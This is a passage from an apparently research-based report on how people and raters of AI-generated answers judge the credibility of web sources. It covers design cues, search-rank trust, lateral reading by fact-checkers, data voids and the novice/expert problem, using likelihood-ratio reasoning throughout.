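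The table has no row for named authors or references because the researchers had no category for either. They think some comments about references probably went uncounted. In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts who judged some of the same sites cared much more about where the information came from and less about how the sites looked.

Visitors also seem to rely more on appearance when they can't judge the content. Comments on finance sites mentioned design more often than comments on health sites did (54.6% vs. 41.8%) and accuracy less often (8.0% vs. 18.7%). Fogg and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known enough about finance to judge the information. Raters often lack the knowledge to judge niche subjects too.

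These figures show what people noticed and chose to write down, which may differ from what decided their verdict. The design category was also very broad, covering everything from fonts to photographs. The participants had little at stake, and the researchers expected design to matter less, though still to matter, to someone looking up a relative's illness. A rater working through a long queue of answers is probably more like the charity volunteers than like that person.

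### A cue has to be noticed first

In an earlier telephone poll of 1,500 American internet users, people had called privacy policies vital to a website's credibility. Yet hardly anyone mentioned them when judging real sites. Fogg, in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, explains the contradiction by splitting the judgment into two steps. A visitor first has to notice a feature (*prominence*) and then has to give it a good or bad meaning (*interpretation*). If either step is missing, the feature has no effect:

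prominence × interpretation = effect on credibility

Suppose a privacy policy raises trust by 10 points among visitors who notice it, but only one in 100 does. It then raises average trust by 0.1 points. If 80 visitors in 100 notice a handsome logo that adds only 2 points, it raises average trust by 1.6 points. The telephone poll measured only interpretation, or how people judge a feature once they notice it, because the interviewer had already drawn their attention to the privacy policy.

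Fogg uses the same idea to explain a 1999 experiment in which spelling mistakes hurt a page's credibility more when readers had a greater need for the information. He argues that motivated readers notice more mistakes. They might also judge each mistake more harshly, and the experiment's result alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Fogg calls the theory preliminary and accepts that it may look like organised common sense.

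The theory implies that the layout of the rating screen matters as much as the instructions raters receive. WebGPT's rating screen, for example, displayed the domain name prominently but did not show the page's design. Telling raters to consider the author may achieve little if they have to open the page and search for a name.

### Rules of thumb

People often interpret what they notice by using rules of thumb, or *heuristics*. Metzger, Flanagin and Medders (2010), in *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online*, held focus groups with 109 people and found that most relied on others to help them judge credibility. Their shortcuts included:

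- **Reputation:** trusting a name they recognise.
- **Endorsement:** trusting what other people recommend.
- **Consistency:** believing a claim because several sites agree on it.
- **Violated expectations:** distrusting a site that does something odd, such as asking for personal details it doesn't need.

Focus groups record what people say they do, which can differ from what they do, as with the privacy policies. But if the account is right, a rater has few shortcuts for judging a niche source. The rater doesn't recognise the name, has no recommendation to go on, and can check consistency only by searching elsewhere. The easiest remaining test on the page itself is whether anything looks wrong, and a competently made fraudulent site can pass it.

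*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) describes how technology triggers the rules of thumb people use to judge credibility. The name stands for four features of digital media: modality (such as text or video), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Each feature supplies cues that can trigger a rule stored in memory, and the rule produces a judgment. For example, a reader who applies the rule "length implies strength" may glance at a long article and conclude that it makes a strong case. A cue has this effect only if the reader notices it and the rule comes easily to mind and seems relevant.

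In an interview with Project Information Literacy, Sundar gave two more examples. People may trust video more than text because they believe what they can see, and they may assume that a story chosen by a machine is free of ideological bias. Raters could make a similar assumption about links chosen by an AI system, though Sundar was talking about online media in general.

Sundar also argues that people are often unaware of using a heuristic and can only report that a message feels credible. Counts of written comments, like the ones above, would miss any cue that people use without realizing it.

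### Treating the top search result as the best source

Fogg's participants visited two sites that the researchers had picked. In *Trust Online*, Hargittai, Fullerton and colleagues (2010) studied how people choose sites for themselves. They watched 102 first-year students at a Chicago university look up answers to about a dozen questions, on subjects ranging from Darwin's voyage to emergency contraception. The students could use any website and didn't know that the researchers were interested in credibility.

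More than a quarter of participants said they had picked a site because it was the first search result. When the researcher asked one student what site she was on, she knew only that it was "the first thing that came up". Another believed that the shaded links at the top of the page were the most relevant, but they were advertisements.

Only 10% of the students mentioned an author or an author's credentials, and none of them checked, even when they had just said that they should. In a survey, the same students had claimed to check who the author was at least sometimes. However, 48% compared one site with another at least once, though students' survey answers about comparing sites did not predict who did it.

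Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (*In Google we trust*, 2007) tested the influence of rank by secretly rearranging Google's results. One group of students saw the normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw all ten results in reverse. Students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions were less relevant to the task. Those who saw poorer rankings looked more carefully but still did worse.

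A later German replication, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, had more mixed results. Position influenced where students looked more than relevance did, but relevance determined what they clicked. Students who saw the reversed list spent 37.6 seconds on the results page, while those who saw the normal list spent 16.5 seconds. With only 25 students divided among three groups, the experiment was too small to show that people in general have become less trusting.

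A click doesn't prove trust, since someone may choose the top result because it is quickest to reach. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) notes that earlier studies linking rank to clicks had not directly tested whether trust was the reason. Hargittai's interviews are more direct evidence, because some students gave rank as their reason for choosing a result. Raters of AI answers may not see a ranking, but they see a few links that a system has picked out of many, and they could likewise treat that selection as a sign of quality.

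### How to measure what a cue is worth

A cue is useful if credible sites have it more often than unreliable ones do. Statisticians express this as a *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = share of credible sites with the cue / share of unreliable sites with the cue

To update a judgment, a rater would multiply the odds that a site is credible by the ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the cue carries no information.

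Suppose 100 of 200 websites about herbal remedies are credible. Eighty of the credible sites list references, but only 20 of the others do, so the likelihood ratio is 4. A rater who opens one of the 200 sites at random and sees a reference list can raise their estimate of the chance that it is credible from 50% to 80%.

Then the people who run the unreliable sites learn that references impress visitors, and 72 of those sites now have a list. The ratio falls to 80/72, or about 1.1, and a reference list raises the chance that a site is reliable only to about 53%. The list looks the same, so the rater may trust it as much as before. A missing list is also weaker evidence against a site, lowering the chance to about 42% instead of 20%.

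The chance that a site is credible also depends on how many of the sites are credible to begin with. If only a tenth were, even the original ratio of 4 would raise that chance from 10% to only about 31%.

Raters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Three cues with a ratio of 4 each multiply to 64, which is very strong evidence, but multiplying them is valid only if the cues are independent. If a single website template supplies the clean layout, the "about" page and the reference list, a rater learns little more from seeing all three than from seeing one.

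### What the common cues are worth

The studies above measured how often people used each cue, not its likelihood ratio. The rules for domain names and how hard each cue is to copy still give a rough idea of how informative it is.

**Domain endings.** Some of Hargittai's students trusted .org sites more than .com sites, and one said his source was credible "because it ends in org". The ending may once have been meant for non-profit organisations, but anyone can register a .org name, so it deserves no more trust than .com. But only accredited American colleges and universities can register a .edu name, with some older exceptions, and .gov is for American government bodies. These endings are good evidence of who controls a site, but a university may host student coursework that no expert has reviewed. Most universities and governments outside the United States use other endings, so the absence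 of .edu or .gov means little.

**Design.** A professional look once required some money or skill, which might have kept out the most careless publishers. Cheap templates removed most of that barrier. Poor design is also weak evidence against a niche source, since a volunteer can be an expert on a local lighthouse without knowing how to lay out a page. Visitors in Fogg's study also treated a technical fault as a lack of credibility. An entertainment site that often failed to load won only about 12% of its comparisons.

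Readers can use an author's name to check their expertise, but a name is easy to make up. The useful evidence is a record of the author elsewhere, such as a university page or earlier publications, and none of the students in Hargittai's study looked for it.

**References.** The value of a reference list, however long, depends on whether the works exist and support the site's claims. A rater has to open some of them to find out. Even professional historians have wrongly trusted a site with an official-looking logo and a list of references.

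Fogg's participants mostly disliked advertising, and pop-ups always seemed to hurt a site's credibility. But respectable newspapers carry advertisements, while a lobby group can pay for a site without any. The Port Ansel cottage firm doesn't need them either, because its whole website exists to sell holidays. Asking what the publisher stands to gain is more useful than checking for advertisements.

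Many checklists for evaluating websites include these same features, so imitators can use the checklists to decide what to include. Language models have made imitation even easier, since one person can now produce hundreds of fluent articles, each with an invented author, a portrait and plausible references. This should push the likelihood ratios of all these features closer to 1. It also weakens the consistency shortcut, because one publisher can make several sites that agree with each other. Measuring how far the ratios have fallen would require counting the cues on reliable and unreliable sites, including generated ones, and repeating the count over time.

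### When shortcuts work

Shortcuts are sometimes justified. Sundar describes heuristics as generalisations that people often refine with experience, and notes that they can support careful analysis as well as replace it. In Fogg's study, the three health sites that visitors found most credible included those of the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health. A rater who recognises either name can reasonably spend less time judging the site.

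A reputation for accuracy is a useful cue because it is too expensive for an unreliable source to fake. Suppose a dishonest seller expects to make $5,000 by looking trustworthy. It will pay $200 for a good design, but it won't spend ten years and $100,000 building a reputation for accuracy. Dishonest sites will therefore often have good design but rarely a long record of accuracy. One of Fogg's participants reasoned similarly about CNN, writing that it would not risk its reputation on unfounded claims. This reasoning holds only if people would find out about serious errors and the reputation covers the subject in question.

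Cues that are hard to fake help less with niche sources, because good niche sources often lack them too. The Port Ansel keeper's grandchildren might put his log online on a plain page, with no institution or reputation behind it. A rater who accepts only hard-to-fake cues would give that page a low rating, even though it is the best source for the date.

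## Why did fact-checkers judge websites better than historians and students?

*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) found that professional fact-checkers judged unfamiliar websites faster and more accurately than historians or Stanford students. The fact-checkers left each site early and looked up who was behind it, while most of the others stayed and studied the page. In an earlier study by Wineburg, historians reading documents about the Battle of Lexington almost always looked at where a document came from before they read it, but most of the historians he later tested on the web did not do the same.

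### Forty-five people on live websites

Wineburg and McGrew recruited ten historians with doctorates who taught at colleges in California and Washington state, ten fact-checkers from well-regarded news and fact-checking organisations, and 25 first-year students at Stanford. Each person spent about 45 minutes on six online tasks while thinking aloud. The researchers asked participants to work as they normally would, and reminded them before each task that they could leave the site and open new tabs.

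The researchers recorded the participants' screens, timed them and marked the quality of their conclusions. To check the marking, McGrew and an assistant each scored about a quarter of the responses and agreed 92% of the time. Wineburg and McGrew describe three of the six tasks in detail and say that the others gave broadly consistent results. McGrew and Wineburg later published the study in an academic journal as *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), with the same 45 participants and main conclusions.

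### Two organisations for pediatricians

In one task, participants had up to five minutes on each of two websites to judge how trustworthy it was as a source on bullying. One belonged to the American Academy of Pediatrics, which had 64,000 members and published the field's leading journal. The other belonged to the American College of Pediatricians, a socially conservative group that broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College had an estimated 200 to 500 members and published no journal. Its article was laid out much like a scientific paper, with an abstract, short sections and a list of references, and advised schools not to build anti-bullying programmes around any particular group of students.

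Participants earned two points for a specific, correct description of a site, one for a vague description, and none for a wrong conclusion, such as that the two organisations were equally trustworthy. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable and got full marks for both sites. On the College's site, the historians averaged 0.7 points and the students 0.16. Five historians wavered between the two organisations, and 60% of students chose the College as more reliable.

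Seven of the ten historians commented on the College's references. One said they were "all academic journals", but of the ten references, two led to Yahoo News blogs, one to an online dictionary and one to an advocacy group. Students also liked the official-sounding name, the bullet points and the lack of advertisements. One student guessed from the .org address that a government agency might have subsidised the site.

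Wineburg and McGrew call this *vertical reading*, which means judging a site only by its own pages. They think these readers treated the College's site as a medical organisation's because it looked the way people expect such a site to look.

The fact-checkers used *lateral reading*, or leaving an unfamiliar site early to look it up in other sources. The name comes from the row of browser tabs this opens. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name. He read on Wikipedia why the group had split from the Academy and found links to newspaper and advocacy reports. He returned to the article 80 seconds later and interpreted its advice that "no group should be singled out" as a reference to gay students and students of colour. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

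The American College of Pediatricians rejected the study's conclusions in a November 2017 reply, available as *Commentary on a Stanford University Study* (2023). The College called the fact-checkers "opinion checkers" and said they had ignored the article and relied on the College's critics. It praised the historians and students for examining the text and references, and argued that published research supported its advice.

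The College has an obvious interest in the matter, but part of its objection is sound. An organisation's reputation can't show which anti-bullying programmes work, and the task did not require anyone to find out. But participants had to judge whether the site was trustworthy, and outside reports are relevant to that. For example, Francis Collins, who led the US National Institutes of Health, had complained that the College took language from his book out of context and presented misleading information. A reader would be unlikely to learn this from the College's own pages. The historians' comments on the references were mostly about the journals' names.

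### Who is behind minimumwage.com?

Another task began with an article on minimumwage.com that used Denmark as an example to argue that higher wages would raise food prices and make jobs scarcer. The site's "About" page named the Employment Policies Institute as the organisation behind it, and the institute described itself as a non-profit that sponsored nonpartisan research. But Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels, was behind both. Neither website disclosed this, so even a very careful vertical reader could not have discovered it.

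Participants had five minutes to evaluate the site. Anyone who had not reached the institute's website by then was told that someone else was paying for minimumwage.com and got three more minutes to find out who. The scores below are from before this prompt and run from 0 (a judgment based on surface features) to 4 (identifying the public relations firm).

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
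|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before the prompt | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Average time to find the institute | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Share who reached the firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to reach the firm, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

Four-fifths of the students needed the prompt, so their average time to find the institute partly depends on how long the researchers waited to give it. But four-fifths also spent none of the first five minutes investigating who was behind the site. One of them spent two minutes on an interactive map of state wages, longer than he had spent on the article.

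Three historians never left minimumwage.com. Two others left after an average of 26 seconds and searched much as the fact-checkers did. They had also judged the College's site correctly. Their success suggests that how people searched mattered more than their profession.

This task gives the clearest evidence of the three because whether participants found the firm is a matter of fact. It shows who could identify a source's interests, but not who could tell whether the article was true, since a lobbying firm might still report Danish prices correctly.

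### Who paid for the lawsuit?

The fact-checkers were the slowest group in the third task. Participants read a news article about *Vergara v. California*, in which nine students sued the state over its job protections for teachers. The case cost more than a million dollars, but the article did not mention who had paid for it. Participants then had five minutes to find out. It was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded an organisation called Students Matter.

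On average, students found his name in 1 minute 42 seconds, historians in 2 minutes 1 second and fact-checkers in 2 minutes 8 seconds. Yet the fact-checkers scored 3.6 out of 4, compared with 2.4 for historians and 2.3 for students. To get full marks, participants had to confirm the answer in an established source, such as the *Los Angeles Times*, and at least one other source. Those who found the right name but relied on a single questionable site got one point.

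One student found Welch in 34 seconds on a website created by a teachers' union, and accepted the name without remarking on the site's slant. A fact-checker took 50 seconds. She spent nearly 20 of them reading the search results before she clicked on anything, and skipped the first three because all were affiliated with Students Matter. She then found Welch's name in Wikipedia and confirmed it in *The Washington Post*. Wineburg and McGrew call pausing to read the results before clicking *click restraint*.

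Both answers were correct. The fact-checker's extra work would have protected her from an error on the union's page, but the page happened not to contain one. Her higher mark also reflects the researchers' view of how people should search. The statistical evidence is also weaker for this task, because Wineburg and McGrew report a significant difference only between fact-checkers and students. They print the same overall test statistic for this task as for the College's website, which is probably a copying error.

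One historian never found Welch, possibly because of his training. He used Wikipedia's references to find a primary source, the original court brief, and spent almost three minutes examining it, but it did not mention Welch. The brief might have been a sensible place to begin a history of the case, but reading it was a slow way to find out who paid. In the Lexington study, Wineburg had given the historians all the documents they needed, whereas on the web they had to find the useful ones themselves.

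### The steps of lateral reading

One fact-checker's work on minimumwage.com shows the method from start to finish:

1. **Leave early.** She looked at the article for six seconds, then opened the "About" page and saw the name of the Employment Policies Institute.
2. **Search for the organisation by name.** She glanced at the institute's description of itself, called it "profoundly not helpful", and searched Google for the name about half a minute into the task.
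3. **Scan the results before clicking.** She skipped the first four and chose SourceWatch, a site with an entry on the institute. It described the institute as one of several front groups that a public relations firm had created.
4. **Corroborate.** She followed SourceWatch's citation to a National Public Radio story and searched the text for the institute's name. A *New York Times* reporter had visited the address and seen no evidence of an institute office.
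5. **Return.** A little over two minutes into the task, she went back to minimumwage.com and concluded that it was "advancing an agenda".

She read the site's "About" page only to get a name she could search for, and she didn't stop at the first critical result. The fact-checkers visited an average of six sites before reaching a conclusion on this task.

Teachers use a shorter version called SIFT, which *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) summarises as "Stop, Investigate the source, Find better coverage, and Trace claims" to their original context.

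Lateral reading works because a site's owner has much less control over what other people publish about it. Berman and Company could call its institute nonpartisan on its own pages, but it could not change the *New York Times* reporter's account. Outside reports can also introduce contradictions that prompt readers to consider the sources. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* points out that lateral readers have to assemble their own set of documents to judge credibility and corroborate facts.

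A reader who leaves the page also has to know how to search. In the minimum-wage task, one historian searched for the site as "minimum wage.com", with a space and no quotation marks, and every result came from the organisation she was trying to investigate. She added the word "conservative?", which didn't help, then gave up and clicked on the site's own "Research" tab. Wineburg and McGrew suggest she should have put the name in quotation marks and added a word such as "funding".

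The fact-checkers also knew that publishers can push their own pages up the search results, and knew the political leanings of many news sites. Without this knowledge, a reader can find the right fact but draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Measuring what matters*, American ninth-graders evaluated a climate website. After lessons in lateral reading, some found that fossil fuel companies such as Exxon Mobil funded the site and took this as a reason to trust it.

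### A national test of high-school students

Stanford undergraduates are an unusually able group, so their mistakes might suggest that younger students would do at least as badly. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Students’ Civic Online Reasoning*, gave six tasks to 3,446 American high-school students whose backgrounds matched the national profile. The students had a live internet connection and wrote short answers. These are the results for three of the tasks:

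| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a climate website is reliable, when the organisation behind it has ties to the fossil fuel industry | 96% never learned of the ties |
| Decide whether an anonymous Facebook video is strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States, when the footage comes from Russia | Just over half said yes |
| Tell news stories from advertisements on the home page of *Slate*, an online magazine | Two-thirds could not |

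Ninety percent of students received no credit on four of the six tasks, according to the Stanford History Education Group's *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*. Only three students tracked down the source of a video they were shown, although a quick search would have turned up articles exposing it. Nearly all the students who rejected the video must therefore have had some other reason.

The students relied on much the same cues as the Stanford undergraduates had, including a site's look, its domain ending, its "About" page and how much information it contained. In the Stanford History Education Group's *National Study of High School Students’ Digital Skills Paints Worrying Portrait*, Breakstone says that "they did what they've been taught to do". Many schools teach students to work through a checklist of features on the page.

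Stanford News' *High school students are unprepared to judge the credibility of information* (2019) reports that an outside firm, Gibson Consulting, scored the answers. This makes it less likely that the researchers' hopes influenced individual marks, but the marking scheme still favoured their preferred method. According to The Almanac's *In the age of fake news, Stanford study finds high schoolers unskilled* (2019), the researchers were looking for lateral reading in every task. A student who knew enough science to find errors on the climate website but didn't investigate its funding might therefore have scored poorly. The video result is less open to this objection because it is a simple yes-or-no count.

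Students may also do better with less deceptive material. In *Adolescents' credibility justifications when evaluating online texts*, students could generally tell more credible texts from less credible ones, but they averaged only 20 out of 48 points for explaining their judgments. Difficulty with lateral reading is probably not confined to the United States. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* notes that Swedish students may find it hard too, especially those who think they are good at it.

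### Would the method work as well for raters?

In Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility*, Wineburg described the participants in his study with McGrew as "the opposite of a random sample." He and McGrew had chosen people they expected to be good at the tasks. That makes the historians' mistakes more striking, but ten historians are too few to represent the profession.

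All ten fact-checkers traced minimumwage.com to the public relations firm, but only six of the ten historians did. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because if four of the 20 people would have failed whatever their profession, chance would put all four in the same group about 9% of the time. The gap in scores before the prompt is much stronger evidence, since Wineburg and McGrew calculate that chance would produce one that large only about three times in a thousand.

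The fact-checkers were also younger than the historians (34 on average, compared with 47) and may have been more comfortable with a browser. Age can't be the whole explanation, because the 18- and 19-year-old students usually did worst.

A more serious limitation of Wineburg and McGrew's study is that it compares people with years of different practice. The fact-checkers evaluated online information every day, while most historians still work mainly with printed documents. The study therefore can't show how much a historian or a rater would improve by adopting the fact-checkers' method. Trials that teach lateral reading are better evidence of that. The short time limits also favoured people who search quickly, and Wineburg and McGrew expect that everyone would have reached better conclusions in an hour. But raters rarely have an hour, so the limits make the study more relevant to them.

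GopherCite's instructions to raters ruled out lateral reading, and WebGPT's did not require it. Even a professional fact-checker following either set of instructions might have trusted minimumwage.com, because the evidence against it was on other sites.

The choice of websites limits the findings most. Wineburg and McGrew used American sites on political and social issues, and two of the three sites participants evaluated looked more neutral than they were. Only the Academy's site was clearly sound, so the study provides little evidence about how often lateral readers wrongly reject a good source.

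All three organisations were also prominent enough that other people had written about them. A rater who searches for the Port Ansel keeper's log may find only the page his grandchildren made. The fact-checkers' tasks did not test what to conclude when a search finds no outside sources.

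## What can a rater do when little is known about a source?

Lateral reading works only if others have written about the source. A rater who searches for the Port Ansel keeper's log finds almost nothing, even though it is a good source. Suppose someone also set up a "Port Ansel Heritage Trust" last month, with a logo and forty machine-written articles. A search for the trust would also find almost nothing, so the rater can't use the results to decide which of the two to believe.

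For some unreliable sources, a search finds plenty of supporting material, but it all comes from the same organization. Suppose a supplement company invents the phrase "tidal cell therapy" and uses it across an institute, a podcast and several news-like sites that it runs. A search for the phrase would return a full page of results that agree with each other because the company published them all.

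### Data voids

In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) define data voids as search terms for which there is little or no relevant material, or only very bad material. Golebiewski worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and boyd worked at Microsoft Research and the institute Data & Society.

According to the summary on Data & Society's *Data Voids* page, most data voids are harmless until something, such as breaking news or a reporter's unfamiliar phrase, sends many people to search for the same term. Manipulators sometimes rush to fill the void with conspiracy stories. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls people who built many pages around a new term without steering readers to any one site. The supplement company does much the same, so a rater who copies "tidal cell therapy" from an AI answer into a search engine will find the company's own pages.

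### Searching can make false news more believable

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested the common advice to look up a suspicious story. Americans read popular news articles and judged the main claim true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as correct. These are the results for the false or misleading articles:

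| Study | Comparison | People | Rise in "true" ratings after searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, within 48 hours of publication | 1,748 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | 1,010 | 7.1 points |
| 3 | Same articles as study 2 with new people, months later | 982 | 6.6 points |
| 4 | Same people before and after, COVID-19 articles only | 386 | 6.7 points |
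| 5 | Separate groups, with searching required | 1,072 | 10.7 points |

In study 2, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to "false". Some people might have changed their answers on a second look even without searching, but studies 1 and 5 compared separate groups and found an effect in the same direction.

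Study 5 used a browser plug-in to record people's Google results and rated the news sites in them using scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists grade news sites for reliability. About 38% of people searching about a false article saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites, but neither rose nor fell among those who saw only very reliable sites. People's own searches determined which results they saw, so this comparison can't prove that unreliable results caused the rise in belief.

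Searches that reused an article's wording were more likely to return unreliable sites. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. About 9% of all queries repeated an article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries.

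Searching also increased belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in study 1 and about 2 points in study 2. The gap between belief in true and false articles widened by only 1.5 points in study 1 and narrowed by 5 in study 2. Searching seems to have made people more willing to rate articles as true without making them much better at distinguishing true articles from false ones.

The fact-checkers often disagreed. When Aslett and colleagues kept only articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their rating, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. The experiments also only prompted participants to search and did not teach them lateral reading.

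### Does it depend on how people search?

*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data from study 5 and concluded that how people searched mattered more than whether they searched. Of 765 queries about misleading articles, 354 came from people who ended up believing the article. Their queries shared more words with the headline, and the overlap stayed high as they kept searching. People who correctly rejected the article made slightly more queries (an average of 1.82, compared with 1.53) and saw results with higher NewsGuard scores.

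These are correlations, and people who already doubted an article may have chosen different search terms for that reason. Elsweiler and colleagues therefore used a language model to write queries about the 17 misleading articles. The quality of the results varied with which part of the article the model was given, and weak first queries improved when the model revised them using the full results page. In a further test, prompting people to search better had little effect, though reading the listings in full seemed to help.

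Other experiments have found that searching can lower belief in false claims. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after an internet search, and their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The subject alone can't explain why this result differs from that of Aslett and colleagues, whose study 4 also concerned COVID-19.

The most direct evidence for raters comes from *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), in which 560 people judged the accuracy of AI answers. Each person saw nine answers, some correct and others with minor or major errors. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw three Google results for each question, and a third had to run their own searches. Both groups with search results rated the false answers lower than the first group did. Only the people who ran their own searches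 rated the correct answers higher than the first group did.

Nahar and colleagues left out obscure topics, so their participants were unlikely to encounter a data void. They also supplied a ready-made query, which participants could change. Starting from the user's question instead of the answer's wording may have kept some people from searching with the terms of a false claim, but the researchers did not test this. A rater can do the same by searching for "does tidal cell therapy work" and then for the illness it is supposed to treat.

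### What is true, or whom to believe?

A rater who finds no useful coverage could try to judge the claim directly. According to *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information*, the psychologists Rainer Bromme and Susan Goldman, among others, have argued that it is often more feasible to judge the source, by asking "Whom do I believe?" instead of "What is true?"

*Informed trust in science* uses the example of whether mRNA vaccines could have long-term effects on people's genes. Scientists agree that they don't, but many people online say otherwise, and few members of the public can assess the biology. *Who Speaks for Science?* adds that imitators of science exploit readers who try, by inviting them to weigh the evidence for themselves and then showing them only evidence that supports one conclusion.

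The advice is less useful for simple facts. A rater who can read the date in a scan of the keeper's handwritten log doesn't need to work out whom to trust about it, though it would still help to know that the scan is genuine.

### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman described a harder version of the problem in *Experts* (2001). A novice has to choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other, and has no opinion on the subject that they can rely on. To settle the dispute directly, the novice would need to acquire a large part of the experts' training. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that this is why Goldman and later philosophers looked for ways to assess the experts instead.

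Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use. He was writing about people, not websites, and the last two columns of this table extend his list to raters.

| Goldman's evidence | What a rater might look for | Available in minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether one source answers the other's objections | Only if they have addressed each other |
| Agreement of other experts | Other sources that reached the same conclusion | Often, but their independence is hard to check |
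| Appraisals by third parties | Qualifications, posts, reviews | Often for institutions, seldom for anonymous sites |
| Interests and biases | Who owns or funds the site, and what it sells | Often |
| Track record | Whether earlier claims proved right | Rarely, beyond a few spot checks |

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But Goldman thinks the novice has some reason to favour an expert who rebuts every point over one who never manages a reply. He warns that a quick, smooth reply may show only skill at debating. Fluent AI prose poses a similar risk because it can make any source's case sound well prepared.

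**Agreement.** More experts on one side should count for more only if they didn't simply copy each other. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios, the same measure that shows how much a surface cue is worth. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y mean that each of two experts believes it. The ratio for both together is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

If Y believes everything X believes, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. If a rater starts with a 50% belief in a claim and X's support has a ratio of 3, the rater's belief rises to 75%. An independent second expert with the same ratio would raise it to 90%, but a follower would leave it at 75%. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y repeats only 40% of X's claims but is equally likely to repeat true and false ones.

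Three travel sites that date the end of the Port Ansel lighthouse to 1962 may all have copied the cottage firm. Identical wording or the same odd mistake would suggest copying. Two archives that hold different records and give the same year would be much better evidence than a dozen travel sites.

Goldman thinks a source's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to learn. He cites a study of new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The fact-checkers who investigated minimumwage.com found the firm behind it within minutes, but an obscure site may hide its owner entirely.

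Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only an astronomer can judge the prediction now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can check it. People who repeatedly get such predictions right must know something that others don't. Goldman concedes that novices can seldom look up the record they need, and a juror listening to two expert witnesses cannot look it up at all.

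A rater could check a few of the source's other claims as a substitute for a track record. Suppose careful local-history sites get 95% of easily checked facts right and careless ones get 70%. If a rater initially thinks a site is equally likely to be careful or careless, and checks three such facts, the chance that it is careful rises from 50% to about 71% if all three are correct. If one is wrong, the chance falls to about 23%. This calculation assumes the errors are independent. A fraudulent site could also pass the test by copying the easily checked facts and inventing the claim that matters.

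### When an empty search means something

A lack of coverage elsewhere counts against a claim only if other outlets would have reported it were it true. Project Information Literacy's *Information Literacy for Mortals* describes teaching students to ask whether other reliable outlets report a story, and to be suspicious if they don't and it is the sort of story many would cover.

A rater who knows little about a source can search for other coverage and ask who would have written about the subject if it were real. If an unknown blog says that a prime minister resigned yesterday, and the claim is true, there is perhaps a 1% chance of finding no other report, so an empty search almost refutes the blog. An empty search is much weaker evidence against a keeper's log from an obscure lighthouse. There might be a 90% chance of finding no outside coverage if the log is genuine and a 95% chance if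 it is invented, so finding none would lower a rater's belief in the log from 50% to about 49%. These percentages are guesses, but a rater can ask the question without doing any arithmetic.

What a rater can find out also depends on where they look. An English-language search that finds nothing is weak evidence about a Norwegian harbour archive. Searching for its Norwegian name might turn up a listing in a national catalogue.

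### Accepting a bad source and rejecting a good one

A polished appearance and references can lead a rater to accept an unreliable source. In four online experiments with between 382 and 605 Americans each, O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021) presented false claims, including one that a fictional virus was a bioweapon. Although trust in science is usually an asset in a rater, people who trusted science were more likely to believe and share the claims when they contained scientific references. The invented Port Ansel Heritage Trust could mislead raters in the same way with a page of citations to real history journals that never mention the lighthouse.

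A cautious rater can make the opposite mistake and reject a good source. Suppose an AI answer about medieval church bells cites a journal that a county history society prints twice a year. The editors know the subject well, but the website is plain and a search finds nothing about them. The rater marks the citation down because some equally obscure journals publish poor work. The same rater might reject the Norwegian archive because it needs translating, or a retired lighthouse engineer's blog because it is a blog. Yet the engineer may have posted scans of the maintenance records, have nothing to sell and know more about the lamp than anyone else.

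Experiments by Aslett and colleagues offer indirect evidence that people underrate true claims from sources with weak credentials. When people searched for information about true articles from low-quality outlets, the share who called the articles true rose by 8 to 23 percentage points across all five studies. The effect for mainstream outlets was smaller and less consistent, perhaps because most people already believed those articles. Aslett and colleagues suggest that people believed the low-quality outlets' true stories after finding similar coverage elsewhere. But the low-quality outlets were popular and had poor reputations, so they only partly resemble a sound niche source, whose claims may not be covered elsewhere.

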